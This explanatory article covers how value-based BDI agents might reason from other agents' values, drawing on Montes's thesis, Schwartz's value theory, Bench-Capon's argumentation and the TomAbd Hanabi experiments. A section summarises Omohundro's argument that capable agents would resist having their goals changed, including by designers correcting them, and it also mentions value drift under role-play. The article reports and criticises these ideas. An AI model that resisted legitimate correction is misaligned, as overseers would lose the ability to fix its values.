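# Run-time value change in artificial agents: reasoning from the values of others

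## What it means for a software agent to have values and to change them

Run-time value change is the ability of a computer program that acts on values, such as equality or achievement, to judge by different values while it is running. A program might need this ability to reach an agreement with another. Suppose two fishers, Alice and Bob, share a stretch of open water where some spots yield more than others. Without a rule, they may both head for the best spot and fight over it. They could agree that whoever reaches a spot first may fish there, or that Alice announces a spot in advance and has the right to it if she then goes there. A program represents each fisher, and Alice's program has to propose a rule that Bob's will accept. Scoring the rules by her values shows which one suits her, but not which one Bob will accept. To work that out, her program would have to judge the rules as Bob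 would.

Nieves Montes worked through this example in the doctoral thesis *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (2023) and built a program that does the judging.

### Agents, beliefs and plans

In this literature, an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses its actions with some independence. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, possibly with people among them, acting in a shared environment. Its norms are the explicit rules that oblige, permit or forbid something. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023), a position paper with the same title as the thesis, describes the mismatch behind Alice's difficulty, which is that norms bind everyone in the system while each agent has its own values. In the fishery, the same rule will be judged by two sets of values.

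Montes's agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) traces this design to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described human beings as creatures that plan. Beliefs are what the program takes to be true about the world, itself and other agents, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the states of the world it aims at, and they may conflict with one another. Intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing, and they must be consistent. The program repeatedly reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, works out which desires those beliefs make relevant, filters out the unrealistic ones, and acts on the rest.

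A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent acts by following plans, which in most such systems a programmer has written beforehand. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, describe a plan as a recipe and the plan library, the collection of these recipes, as the agent's know-how. A plan typically has a trigger, a context and a body. For a floor-cleaning robot, the trigger might be a low battery, the context a belief that the charging station is free, and the body the steps of driving there and docking. According to *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a robot adopts a plan as its intention when an event matches the plan's trigger and the robot's current beliefs satisfy the plan's context.

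So the same library produces different behaviour when the beliefs are different. The design has no separate component for values, so they have to be represented in an existing one. Agiollo and Omicini classify them as desires, along with goals and preferences. Montes treats a value as a particular type of belief and keeps it in the belief base, the store of facts and rules from which the agent reasons. Under Montes's approach, if Alice's program can replace its own belief base with an estimate of Bob's, it replaces the values it judges by along with the facts.

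### What a value is

For a definition, Montes turns to the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, lists five features on which he found wide agreement among researchers:

1. A value is a belief.
2. It concerns a desirable end state or way of behaving.
3. It applies beyond any one situation.
4. It guides how people choose and evaluate actions, people and events.
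5. It has a rank relative to the person's other values.

By this standard, security and independence are values, while thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) illustrates how people rank values with questions such as whether they attach more importance to achievement or to justice, to novelty or to tradition. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz lists six features of values, including that they are tied to feeling and that trade-offs among several relevant values guide action. A program can make such trade-offs fairly easily, but Montes's agents have no counterpart to feeling.

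Schwartz also claimed that values differ in the type of goal they express. This claim is more useful than the preceding ones to a programmer who has to specify an agent's values. Power, for instance, aims at status, prestige, and control over people and resources, while universalism aims at understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature. Schwartz distinguished ten types and tested the scheme on 25,863 respondents in 44 countries. He arranged the types in a circle, with compatible types next to each other and conflicting types opposite. Achievement is opposite benevolence because a person bent on personal success is likely to neglect others who need help.

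Montes adopts the link between values and goals but not the list of ten values. A value stays abstract until someone specifies what pursuing it means in a given setting, and that meaning varies by setting. For example, Montes and colleagues take gender equality to mean equal pay and advancement for equal work in the workplace, and an even division of chores at home. The program represents such a goal as a meaning function, a formula that scores a state of the world from -1 (strongly opposes the value) to +1 (strongly promotes it). Equality in the fishery can be scored as 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same income.

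Schwartz also holds that values are thoroughly social. He derived his ten types from three requirements that every society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of their interactions, and the survival of the group. Because nobody can meet these alone, people need a language for telling each other their goals, and values provide it. Montes adds that values save effort. If asked why they paid for their groceries, most people would say that it was the right thing to do rather than explain how unpunished theft might bring society down.

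A shared vocabulary also lets people form expectations of one another. If Alice knows that Bob cares about equality, she can guess how he will receive a proposal. Montes adds that her predictions are only as good as the match between the goal Bob actually connects with equality and the goal she believes he connects with it.

### Four ways in which value positions differ

Alice's program therefore needs to know much more than the names of Bob's values. An agent's value position is everything it bases its judgments on, and two positions can differ in four ways.

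Two agents may hold different beliefs about the facts. Alice knows how much of her yield she lost by travelling between fishing spots. Bob, who was fishing elsewhere, assumes she kept all of it, so he thinks she is better off than she is.

People may hold different sets of values. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) report from their work with firefighters that those in Costa Rica had categorically different values from those in Catalonia. Schwartz's account leaves less room for such differences, because it holds that people in all cultures recognise the same ten types of value and disagree mainly about their order. Osman and d'Inverno decline to adopt his list or any other, and they expect new values to keep appearing with new technologies and uses. Their assumption seems safer for a program, because if Bob has a value that Alice's program has no formula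 for, the program cannot score anything by that value until somebody supplies one.

Different communities may mean different things by the same value. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) gives the example of an app through which neighbours ask each other for help. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean that nobody should ask for more help than she offers. This definition was clearly wrong for a community that supported older people, because the older members were expected to ask for help and not to volunteer. That community took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

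Finally, they may give the same values different weights. In Schwartz's survey, people rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 for supreme importance to -1 for a value they oppose. A fisher who rates equality at 7 and achievement at 3 may well want a different rule from one who rates them the other way round, even if they agree on every fact and definition.

It is useful to distinguish the four because they call for different remedies. If Bob is merely wrong about Alice's costs, she can tell him, and that may settle the disagreement without involving anyone's values. A difference in meaning is harder to notice because both parties use the same word. Suppose one fisher earns 10 and the other 5. The formula based on the Gini index gives this outcome a fairly good score for equality, about 0.67. Montes also describes an agent that understands equality as the ratio of the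 lowest income to the highest. Rescaled to run from -1 to +1, that formula gives the same outcome a score of 0. Agents using these two formulas would both favour equality, but only the first would think the outcome promotes it.

### Three things that go by the name of value change

When researchers write that an agent's values change, they may have any of three things in mind.

In a perspective switch, Alice's program temporarily judges by Bob's values. It scores a rule as it believes Bob would, stores the result, and returns to its own beliefs. It then has one more piece of information about Bob, which may be wrong, but its own aims have not changed.

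Alice's program may also act on Bob's values on his behalf. Suppose Bob is away and asks it to settle the rule for him. It then has to pick the rule that does best by his values, even if that rule does worse by Alice's. Her own values can stay as they are, much as a solicitor can pursue a client's claim without sharing the client's wishes. But misjudging Bob's values is more serious here than when Alice is preparing an offer, because he can turn down an offer but has to live with a rule chosen in his name.

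Value revision, by contrast, is a lasting change in an agent's values. People often revise their values. Schwartz reports in *Basic Human Values* that people whose jobs allow them freedom of choice come to attach more importance to self-direction and less to conformity, and that people who suffer economic hardship attach more importance to power and security than those who live in comfort. An agent would similarly revise its values if, after several seasons of fights, it gave more weight to keeping the peace and kept using that weight in its own decisions.

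In Montes's work, reasoning with "dynamic values" means that the program switches perspective and then restores the belief base it started from, though the term could easily suggest that the program revises its values. Osman and d'Inverno do mean that the values themselves become different when they write that values change with context and time.

Montes defines an agent's own values as those a user has handed down to it, so in one sense even Alice's program began with somebody else's values. They count as the program's own because it acts on them by default, when nobody has asked it to consider anyone else's.

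### Attributing a mind to someone else

A perspective switch requires some representation of what Bob believes and wants. Psychologists use the term Theory of Mind for the human ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and to use them in reasoning. Researchers have long disagreed about whether people do this by applying general rules about minds or by imagining themselves in the other's place.

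The best-known test of the ability is the Sally-Anne test. An experimenter uses two dolls to act out a short scene for a child. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne hides the marble in her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the marble move. A child who points to the box has relied on their own knowledge and has not allowed for Sally's false belief. Children begin to get this right at about age four.

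A child who passes the Sally-Anne test remembers where the marble really is while answering from Sally's mistaken belief that it is in the basket. A program that switches perspective must likewise keep its own view while reasoning from another agent's. But the test covers only the first respect in which value positions differ, the facts believed. A program could pass every test of this kind without modelling what Bob means by equality or how much he cares about it. Montes reviewed the existing methods by which BDI agents estimate each other's beliefs and found none that specifically considered the other agent's values.

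Attributions can also contain further attributions. "Alice believes that Bob believes the northern spot is the richest" is a first-order statement, with one mind represented inside another. "Alice believes that Bob believes that Alice believes the northern spot is the richest" is second-order. Alice can likewise estimate how Bob would score a rule, or how Bob thinks she would score it. The second estimate helps her anticipate the offer he expects from her. Montes's program can in principle continue to any depth, but each further layer is an estimate made inside another estimate, and the experiments that Montes reviews suggest a practical limit. Agents that reasoned at the first or second order had a clear advantage over opponents that reasoned at a lower order, but the complexity of going deeper outweighed the benefit.

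### The question and the main views

Alice's program therefore needs an estimate of Bob's position in all four respects and a way to reason from it. Designers still have to decide whether an agent that acts on values should be able, while running, to reason from values other than those it began with, and whether the values it acts on should ever change as a result.

On the fixed-value view, designers give an agent its values before it starts running, and those values never change. Montes found this assumption in all the earlier work on value-based agents that the thesis reviews. Montes, Osman and Sierra want an agent to keep its own values but be able to switch, during a calculation, to the values it believes another agent holds. Others would go further and let an agent's own values change permanently as its circumstances change, or have a community of agents agree on the values its members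 must uphold.

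## The case for fixing an agent's values in advance

Most designers of value-based agents fix the agents' values in advance as a simplifying assumption. These agents can still respond to their circumstances, and some even change the weight they give a value from one decision to the next.

### What changes and what stays the same

*No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that chooses meals for an elderly person. Its four values are following the user's wishes, the user's health, the user's wealth, and sustainability. It can make toast, heat a frozen meal, or get pizza from a local shop or a cheaper multinational chain. The programmer labels the steps of each plan with their effects on these values. For example, making toast adds 20 points to sustainability and takes 10 from health.

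Each value has a target, which stays the same for the robot's whole life. It also has a satisfaction level, which goes up or down with the robot's choices and decays if the robot does nothing for that value for a while. The robot works out how important the value is at the moment from the gap between the two:

importance = salience × (target − satisfaction)², or zero if satisfaction is above the target

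A value's salience is a number that measures how much the value matters to the current goal. If every target is 100 and every salience is 1, health at a level of 50 has an importance of 2,500, and wealth at 80 has an importance of 400. The user's wishes, at 110, are above their target and have no importance. The robot serves the frozen meal when all four values are equally important, and toast when wealth overrides the others.

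This robot's weights change while it runs, but it recalculates them from fixed targets, using a formula that its programmer chose beforehand. A user who got pizza last week and toast today therefore can't conclude that the robot's values have changed, just as a person who orders a salad after a week of rich food has not necessarily come to value health more.

Montes describes a related design by Szabo and colleagues (2020), in which values also influence whether an agent obeys norms. The programmer labels conditions in the world according to which values they promote or demote, and by how much. The agent combines these labels into a single score for how well a state of the world fits its values. The score affects the agent's willingness to comply with a norm, and the agent forms a desire to comply only if that willingness passes a threshold. It also checks the expected result of an intention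 against its values. New information may therefore lead the agent to break a norm it used to obey, but it judges that information by the values it started with.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *States, goals and values*, attach values to changes in the world rather than to states of it. Having $100, for example, promotes wealth only if the agent had less before. Their agents justify an action with a set form of argument, that in the present circumstances they should do it because it will bring about new circumstances that achieve a goal and promote a value. An agent that enters a bar on a hot day might argue that it should drink a pint of lager because this will slake its thirst and make it happier. Once it has drunk the lager, it no longer has the goal, but it still values happiness. On this account, values are persistent aims that explain why an agent wants something in one situation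 and not in another. Two agents may hold different values, rank them differently, and disagree about what promotes them. The model can therefore represent most of the differences between Alice and Bob, although each agent judges by its own values throughout.

Serramià and colleagues, whose work Montes also reviews, use values to choose norms for a whole society. In their 2018 method, the designer ranks the society's values and states which values each possible norm supports. The program turns the ranking into whole-number scores, uses these to score the norms, and searches for a compact and general set that scores well. Their 2020 method ranks entire sets of norms directly from the ranking of values, without numerical scores. Both programs finish before the society starts running. If its members later came to rank equality above achievement, somebody would have to enter the new ranking and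 run the program again.

Montes objects that values in these two methods are only labels. The designer declares that a norm supports equality, and the program never checks the norm's effects. The objection would apply even if the program could change its values while running, because it would only be replacing one set of labels with another.

All the work that Montes reviewed makes the fixed-value assumption, and none of the designs for individual agents allows for the possibility that an agent might need to reason from its peers' values. The review covers a young field with few publications, but the assumption also appears in later work. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, give each agent a standard for every value and let it accept only what meets that standard. An agent that cares a great deal about taste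 will refuse a mediocre coffee, while one that cares little will drink it. The paper assumes that these assessments are static and that other agents cannot access them.

### Earlier models that used other people's values

Reasoning from somebody else's values is older than this review suggests. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) set out a method for calculating which arguments a particular audience should accept, where an audience is a group of people who rank the relevant values in the same order.

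In an example from Bench-Capon's earlier *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, one person argues that the government should raise income tax because this would promote equality. Another argues that it should not, because enterprise deserves a reward. Each argument attacks the other, and an attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. For an audience that puts equality first, the equality argument defeats the enterprise argument and the reverse attack fails, so that audience should accept the tax rise. An audience that puts enterprise first reaches the opposite conclusion by the same steps. Neither audience has made an error of fact or logic, and each can grant that the other's argument appeals to something good.

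Some arguments hold for every audience. Bench-Capon gives the example of Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from Carla's house to save his life. The first argument, based on the value of life, is that Hal was justified. The second, based on property, is that he infringed Carla's rights. The third, also based on property, is that he did not infringe them if he compensates her. Nothing attacks the third argument, and it appeals to the same value as the second, so it succeeds however an audience ranks life and property. With the second argument defeated, everyone should agree that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it. The agreement about payment ends if someone argues, from the value of life, that Hal should have the insulin even if he is too poor to pay. Then only an audience that ranks property above life has to insist on compensation.

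Alice's program could use this method to find out which arguments for a fishing rule would persuade Bob. It would run the calculation once with her ranking of the values and once with his. Bench-Capon also suggested that the program might learn Bob's ranking from the dispute itself, since people often reveal their priorities as they argue. So the idea of a program that learns another party's ranking during a conversation and reasons from it was available in 2003. But the method allows people to differ only in their rankings. It assumes that they share one list of values and agree on which value each argument promotes, so it cannot represent that Alice and Bob mean different things by equality.

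Another line of work concerns what other people will do. Whether Alice should travel to the northern spot depends on whether Bob is going there too. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others*, explain that earlier programs could either assume what Bob would do or construct the argument he would find convincing, which required assumptions about his beliefs, values and preferences. These programs could therefore reason from Bob's values if someone supplied them.

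Atkinson and Bench-Capon then set out to avoid such assumptions. Their method in *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (2018) considers only the beliefs and preferences of the agent doing the reasoning. This is attractive if Alice knows little about Bob and only has to decide where to fish. It is less useful when she has to propose a rule, because Bob will accept or reject it based on his preferences.

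*Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) comes closer to what Alice needs. In its example, two vehicles approach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. If both drive, they crash, and if both wait, neither gets through. Vehicle A takes 20 units of time to pass and vehicle B takes 10, so A would have a shorter wait than B. Each vehicle scores 1 if it goes first. If it waits for the other to pass, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.8.

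A selfish vehicle A might drive on and expect B to stop. An empathic agent pursues its own best outcome only if the other agents would find that outcome acceptable. Otherwise it looks for the outcome with the highest combined score, which Kampik and colleagues calculate by multiplying the agents' scores. Multiplying brings in some fairness, because a very low score for one agent pulls down the product. The product is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if A waits and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 if B waits, so A should wait.

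Vehicle A takes account of how things turn out for B, but it does not adopt B's view of what makes an outcome good. Kampik and colleagues point out that nobody can compare two agents' scores without a common standard, so they add a value system that all the agents share. This system can give Alice and Bob different scores only if a rule has different consequences for them, such as a longer journey for Bob. It could not reflect that Bob minds inequality more than Alice does unless the shared standard already included that difference. The algorithm also takes the other agents' scoring functions as inputs and does not estimate them.

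Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, program each agent's values explicitly and let agents consult one another's values when deciding whom to trust. An agent's trust score for a candidate is the number of values they share minus the number of its own values that conflict with the candidate's, so two shared values and one conflict give a score of 1.

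An agent may also have to choose on behalf of someone else. Suppose Alice asks a carpenter for a red chair, and the carpenter has to find a painter. A cautious carpenter counts only the values all three share and subtracts every value of his own or Alice's that conflicts with the painter's, so his choice depends partly on Alice's values. However, the calculation compares only the names of values. If Alice and the painter both list beauty, that counts as a match, even if they have very different ideas of a beautiful chair.

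These precedents leave a narrower gap than Montes describes. Earlier programs could calculate what follows from another party's ranking, weigh another agent's interests, and compare their own values with those of others. But none of the models above has an agent estimate, while running, both how another agent ranks its values and what that agent means by them, and then judge norms from that estimate. Montes's perspective-switching program combines these steps. The claim to novelty holds for this combination, but not for the general idea of reasoning from the values of others.

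### Predictability and checking

A user who knows an agent's values can often predict what it will do. Cranefield and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for using values. Their example is a person who is trying to lose weight but wants a cake on his birthday. An adviser that values both enjoyment and health can approve the cake and suggest walking to the shop to buy it. The same value explains its advice about food and transport, so the user need not learn a separate rule for each. Cranefield and colleagues also observe that people's values are relatively stable over their lives, which makes values a steady basis for decisions.

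If the adviser could take on new values without notice, what the user knew about it would soon be out of date. But fixed values do not make an agent fully predictable. To predict which meal the robot will choose tonight, its user would also need to know how far each value has fallen below its target, and these numbers change with every meal.

Fixed values also make an agent easier to check before anyone relies on it. In Bench-Capon's framework, a program can quickly find the single set of acceptable arguments for a given ranking of values, as long as no circle of attacks consists entirely of arguments that appeal to the same value. To find out whether an argument is acceptable under every ranking, the program may in the worst case have to repeat the calculation for each possible order of the values. Two values have 2 possible orders, four have 24, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

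Bench-Capon expects the number of rankings to stay manageable in practice, because many disputes involve only two values and a program can usually ignore most of the arguments. Even so, a designer who fixes the ranking has only one case to check, whereas one whose agent can adopt any ranking it comes across has to consider them all. If the agent can also adopt other people's definitions, no finite list of rankings will cover the possibilities.

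Designers can check in advance that Alice's program applies her values correctly, but not that those values will lead to an acceptable rule among fishers who have not yet arrived. As Montes notes in discussing norms, designers of an open system do not know beforehand how many agents will join it or what kind they will be.

### Loyalty and resistance to pressure

The meal robot's main purpose is to support its user, and it judges by the user's values rather than its own or the pizza company's. The user has good reason to want that to continue. Alice has the same reason to want the program she has sent to negotiate for her to keep its values. If it came to care about Bob's income as much as hers, it would no longer represent her, however fair the resulting rule might be.

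Loyalty is a reason to prevent other people from changing the program's values, but not to prevent Alice from changing them. If she comes to care more about equality after a few seasons, a program that keeps her old ranking no longer represents her. The fixed-value designs suit a user whose values stay the same, or who can stop the program and enter new ones.

A program with changeable values would also attract people who want to change them. In an ordinary negotiation, Bob has to offer Alice something she wants. If he could change her program's values, he could get a rule that suits him better without giving up anything, and so could anyone else who dealt with the program. Fixing the values prevents this. The program could still be wrong about the world, though, and Bob could still lie to it about where he has been fishing.

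### Agents that would protect their own goals

The reasons given so far for fixing an agent's values have been the designer's or the user's. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable agent would have its own reason to keep its goals fixed. Such an agent chooses among possible futures according to its present goals. If those goals change, its later self will act on the new ones, so it will probably do less for the present ones and may work against them. The change is therefore usually a bad outcome by the agent's present goals, and the agent will try to prevent it. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent would go to great lengths to stop the arsonist, because it can foresee that it would burn its books afterwards.

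Omohundro allowed for exceptions when changing its goals would help an agent achieve the goals it already has. For example, an agent might give itself a desire for costly revenge and let its opponents know, since they would then be less likely to attack.

This argument predicts how certain agents would behave, but it does not show that their behaviour would be good for anyone else. An agent with a badly specified value would defend it as stubbornly as an agent with a good one, and it might resist a designer who tried to correct the mistake. The argument also applies only to agents that can recognise a change in their goals as something to bring about or prevent. The meal robot has no plan for changing or protecting its targets, which stay fixed because its programmer gave it no way to change them.

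Omohundro's reasoning also does not count against a temporary switch of perspective. Alice's program might expect to make a better offer if it first works out how Bob would judge it. Doing so serves the program's own values if it can rely on getting them back before it acts. Likewise, the book-lover may protect its books better if it tries to understand the arsonist.

### What AI developers ask of their models

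Developers of language models face a similar issue, because people often ask these models to write or speak for someone with different values. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude may take on another voice or persona, much as an actor does, but its underlying values should remain the same. It should resist attempts to change them through manipulation, role-play or persistent pressure. The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so Claude is not lying when it writes a persuasive essay on request or plays a character a user has set up.

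In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model to stay firm when outsiders tamper with its values, but not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct or retrain it. Omohundro's book-lover would treat a developer who corrects its goals the same way as an outsider who tampers with them.

In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, a public account of how its models should behave, OpenAI told models to take an objective point of view by default, but generally to agree to present a view from anywhere in the range of opinion if a user asked for it. A model following this guidance could argue for a tax cut when one user asked and for a tax rise when another did, without changing its own position.

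Both documents set out what the developers want, but researchers who measured whether models keep their values through a long role-play have found some drift.

### Reasoning about other values without adopting them

A defender of fixed values can therefore accept much of what Montes wants. When Alice's program uses Bench-Capon's method to work out what Bob would accept, it puts his ranking into the calculation and leaves hers unchanged. Kampik and colleagues adopt a definition of empathy with the same separation, in which an observer simulates another's state of mind while clearly distinguishing self from other. Alice's values can then stay fixed in the sense that matters most to her, because the program always uses them to choose its own offers.

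On this reading, the reasons for fixing an agent's values in advance mostly count against lasting changes in the values it acts on. With a temporary switch, the designer still has to check that the program restores Alice's values afterwards and never mistakes a conclusion drawn from Bob's values for one drawn from hers. Bob could also influence the result by exaggerating how much he cares about equality in the hope of a better offer. If Alice's program believed him, it would have a false belief about Bob, but it would still be trying to get the best rule for Alice.

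## How an agent takes another's point of view

Montes's argument for switching to Bob's values depends on the kind of rule involved. Some regularities in a group spread by imitation, as when fishers settle into separate spots, and each fisher can choose whether to follow them. Montes's norms are prescriptions, which apply to every member once the group adopts them, so Alice cannot adopt one for herself alone.

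Montes expects agents to settle their norms by bargaining, though the thesis does not develop a bargaining strategy. The norms they agree on will probably not be the best by any agent's values, because each agent makes concessions to get norms closer to its own values than the current ones. Knowing another agent's values is therefore useful even to an agent that doesn't care about the other's interests.

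A proposer who can't evaluate a proposal by the other side's goals can still succeed, although Montes says such a proposal has no chance. Alice could offer her favourite rule, wait for Bob to refuse it, and work down her list. If there are three possible rules and Bob would accept one of them, he will refuse at most two before she reaches it. But if the fishers build their rule from ten clauses, each of which they can include or leave out, there are 1,024 possible rules, and she needs some way of guessing which to try. She could also ask Bob what he wants, though he may have reasons not to tell her.

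Being able to take another agent's point of view does not make Alice's program kinder. *Engineering Pro-social Values in Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2022) presented this ability as a way to build empathetic agents. The thesis, a year later, is more cautious. It acknowledges that an agent with a working Theory of Mind may still pursue its own interests, and that most programs that model other agents do so to compete with them.

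### Rules about minds, or a mind on loan

The two main accounts of how people work out what others think are the theory account and the simulation account. On the theory account, people apply general rules about minds. A child who passes the Sally-Anne test may know, without being able to say so, that people look for things where they last saw them, and apply this rule to Sally. On the simulation account, the child imagines having seen only what Sally saw, works out where to look for the marble, and attributes the answer to Sally. A child using a theory therefore reasons about Sally's beliefs throughout, while a child who simulates reasons about the marble and brings in Sally only at the end.

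Each account has several versions. Some theorists think people arrive at their rules much as scientists do, while others, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, think a mental organ dedicated to psychology matures in the child. Simulation is attractive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, because people who can adapt the resources that guide their own behaviour need not store general information about why others behave as they do.

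Both accounts have critics. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, objects that it would be wasteful for a person to store a very large number of theories about other people. Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, argues that the mistakes adults and children make about other minds do not fit the versions of the simulation account in which an observer's mind "resonates" with the contents of another.

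A programmer has to choose a design, but does not have to settle how people take another's point of view. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2009), in *Modeling agents with a theory of mind*, built a theory version and a simulation version of an agent for virtual training, in which people practise tasks such as firefighting alongside simulated characters. Suppose a virtual firefighter must predict whether its commander, a trainee, will send a crew into a building. In both versions, the firefighter records the beliefs, rules and goals it attributes to the commander. In the theory version, it also has explicit rules about how the commander combines them, for example that someone who wants a result and believes an action will bring it about will take that action. In the simulation version, it runs the attributed beliefs and goals through the same reasoning code it uses for its own decisions.

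The theory version makes the programmer do some of the work twice, writing both the code by which the agent reasons and a description of how others reason. Harbers and colleagues preferred the simulation version. Montes adds that the simulation version is lighter, has code that is easier to reuse, and copes better with agents that do not follow the BDI design. With the simulation version, however, the firefighter will mispredict a commander who reasons differently, even if it has all the commander's beliefs and goals right. If commanders tend to panic, a programmer can write a rule about panic into the theory version.

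A simulation also needs suitable starting beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that to simulate someone who is mistaken, people have to modify their own beliefs in imagination. A program can do this only if it has information about which beliefs to change.

### A program that replaces its own beliefs

Montes and four colleagues built an agent called TomAbd, which gets these starting beliefs from a set of rules. They wrote it in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents, and tested it on the card game Hanabi.

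In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight information tokens to give a hint. A hint identifies which of another player's cards have a particular colour or number. Discarding a card restores a used token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit, and it scores zero if it loses all three. Otherwise, the score is the total number of cards in the stacks, up to 25.

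Suppose that Alice, Bob and Cathy are playing, and the red stack has reached 3. Alice tells Cathy that the card on the right of her hand is her only red one. Cathy's belief base now contains these facts, among others:

- The red stack is at 3.
- Bob has a blue 3.
- Alice has a white 1.
- Cathy's right-hand card is red.

Cathy's program also has rules with conclusions of the form believes(Agent, Fact). One of them might be that a player believes a card to be blue if it is blue and in somebody else's hand. To take Alice's point of view, the program first saves a copy of Cathy's belief base. It then looks for every fact F for which it can derive believes(Alice, F), and replaces the contents of the belief base with those facts. In symbols, where T stands for a belief base and ⊨ for "logically implies":

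T(Cathy, Alice) = { F : T(Cathy) ⊨ believes(Alice, F) }

The estimate includes the red stack, Bob's blue 3 and the colour of Cathy's card. It leaves out Alice's white 1, because Alice cannot see it. The program then reasons from the estimate in its usual way, and afterwards restores the saved copy.

The estimate is still incomplete. Alice can see the number on Cathy's red card, but Cathy cannot, so Cathy's program has no number to put in.

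The same operation gives higher orders of Theory of Mind. To work out what Alice thinks Cathy believes, Bob's program replaces Bob's beliefs with its estimate of Alice's, then derives from that estimate every statement of the form believes(Cathy, F). Each replacement loses information. Bob does not know his own cards, and his program loses Alice's cards when it takes her view and Cathy's when it then takes Cathy's view. With only three players, this leaves what everyone can see or has heard, such as the stacks, the discards and the hints.

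Harbers's agents maintain a record for each person they model. This takes much more memory at higher orders, because every chain of perspectives needs its own record. In a team of five, each player would need 4 records for the first order, 16 more for the second and 64 more for the third. TomAbd builds each estimate only when needed, which saves memory but takes more computing time.

### Working back from a hint to its reason

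Taken literally, Alice's hint lets Cathy know only that her card is red, not what number it is. Tokens are scarce, so a good player would also ask why Alice used one on this card.

TomAbd answers such questions by abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. If rain always wets the deck and it has rained, we can deduce that the deck is wet. Someone who sees a wet deck and supposes that it has rained is using abduction, and may be wrong, since a wave could also have wet the deck.

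Cathy's program contains rules about how players choose their moves. Suppose one rule is to point out the colour of a card that its holder could play straight away. A card is playable if its number is one higher than the top card of its stack. The program uses its estimate of Alice's beliefs to try to prove that Alice would give the hint she gave. The proof requires Cathy's card to be a 4. The estimate doesn't include this fact, but the programmer has listed the colours and numbers of unseen cards among the facts that the program may assume when it cannot prove them. The program assumes that the card is a 4, the proof succeeds, and the assumption becomes a candidate explanation for the hint.

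The program then restores Cathy's own beliefs and checks the explanation against them. If an earlier hint had shown that the card was not a 4, the program would reject the explanation. If Cathy already knew that it was a 4, the program would drop the explanation as uninformative. Otherwise it returns the result, and the developer decides what to do with it, and might have the agent store explanations only when it trusts the player who made the move.

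Often more than one explanation is possible. Suppose the team also uses colour hints to stop people from discarding a 5. Then either a red 4 or a red 5 would explain Alice's hint. TomAbd records that the card must be one or the other. When Cathy's turn comes, its default method follows a rule only if every remaining possibility leads to the same move. Cathy should play a red 4 but keep a red 5, so this hint alone would not make her play the card. If somebody later tells her the number, the program deletes the stored explanation because it no longer adds any information.

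Montes places TomAbd closer to the simulation account. That is right about how the program reasons, since it uses its own inference procedures to work through Alice's position. But its rules about what Alice can see and how she chooses her moves are general statements about other agents, as in the theory account. The results depend heavily on these rules. If Alice gives hints by a different convention, Cathy's program may reason correctly and still form a false belief about its own card.

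### How well it played

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for AI because there are too few hint tokens to tell every player what cards they hold. Players have to convey some of the information through their choice of moves, and an agent that takes every hint literally will miss it.

Montes and colleagues ran 500 games of Hanabi for each team size from two to five, then repeated the same deals with perspective-taking and abduction switched off, for a total of 4,000 games. Every player in a team ran the same program and followed the same simple conventions, adapted from those of an online Hanabi community. Players announced each move before making it, and the others used first-order Theory of Mind to explain it. The table gives the average results, where points per hint is the final score divided by the number of hints given.

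| Players | Score, off | Score, on | Average gain in score | Points per hint, off | Points per hint, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.57 | 18.61 | 27% | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 12.52 | 17.97 | 45% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 11.23 | 16.50 | 49% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 9.23 | 14.42 | 59% | 0.33 | 0.62 |

The improvement was statistically significant for every team size. It takes two hints to tell a player both the colour and the number of a card, so a team that relied on explicit hints alone would need about two hints per point. Teams usually needed fewer than that if they interpreted their hints, and more if they did not. Pairs scored less consistently when the ability to interpret hints was on, with the standard deviation of their scores doubling from 2.93 to 5.92. In larger teams it rose only slightly.

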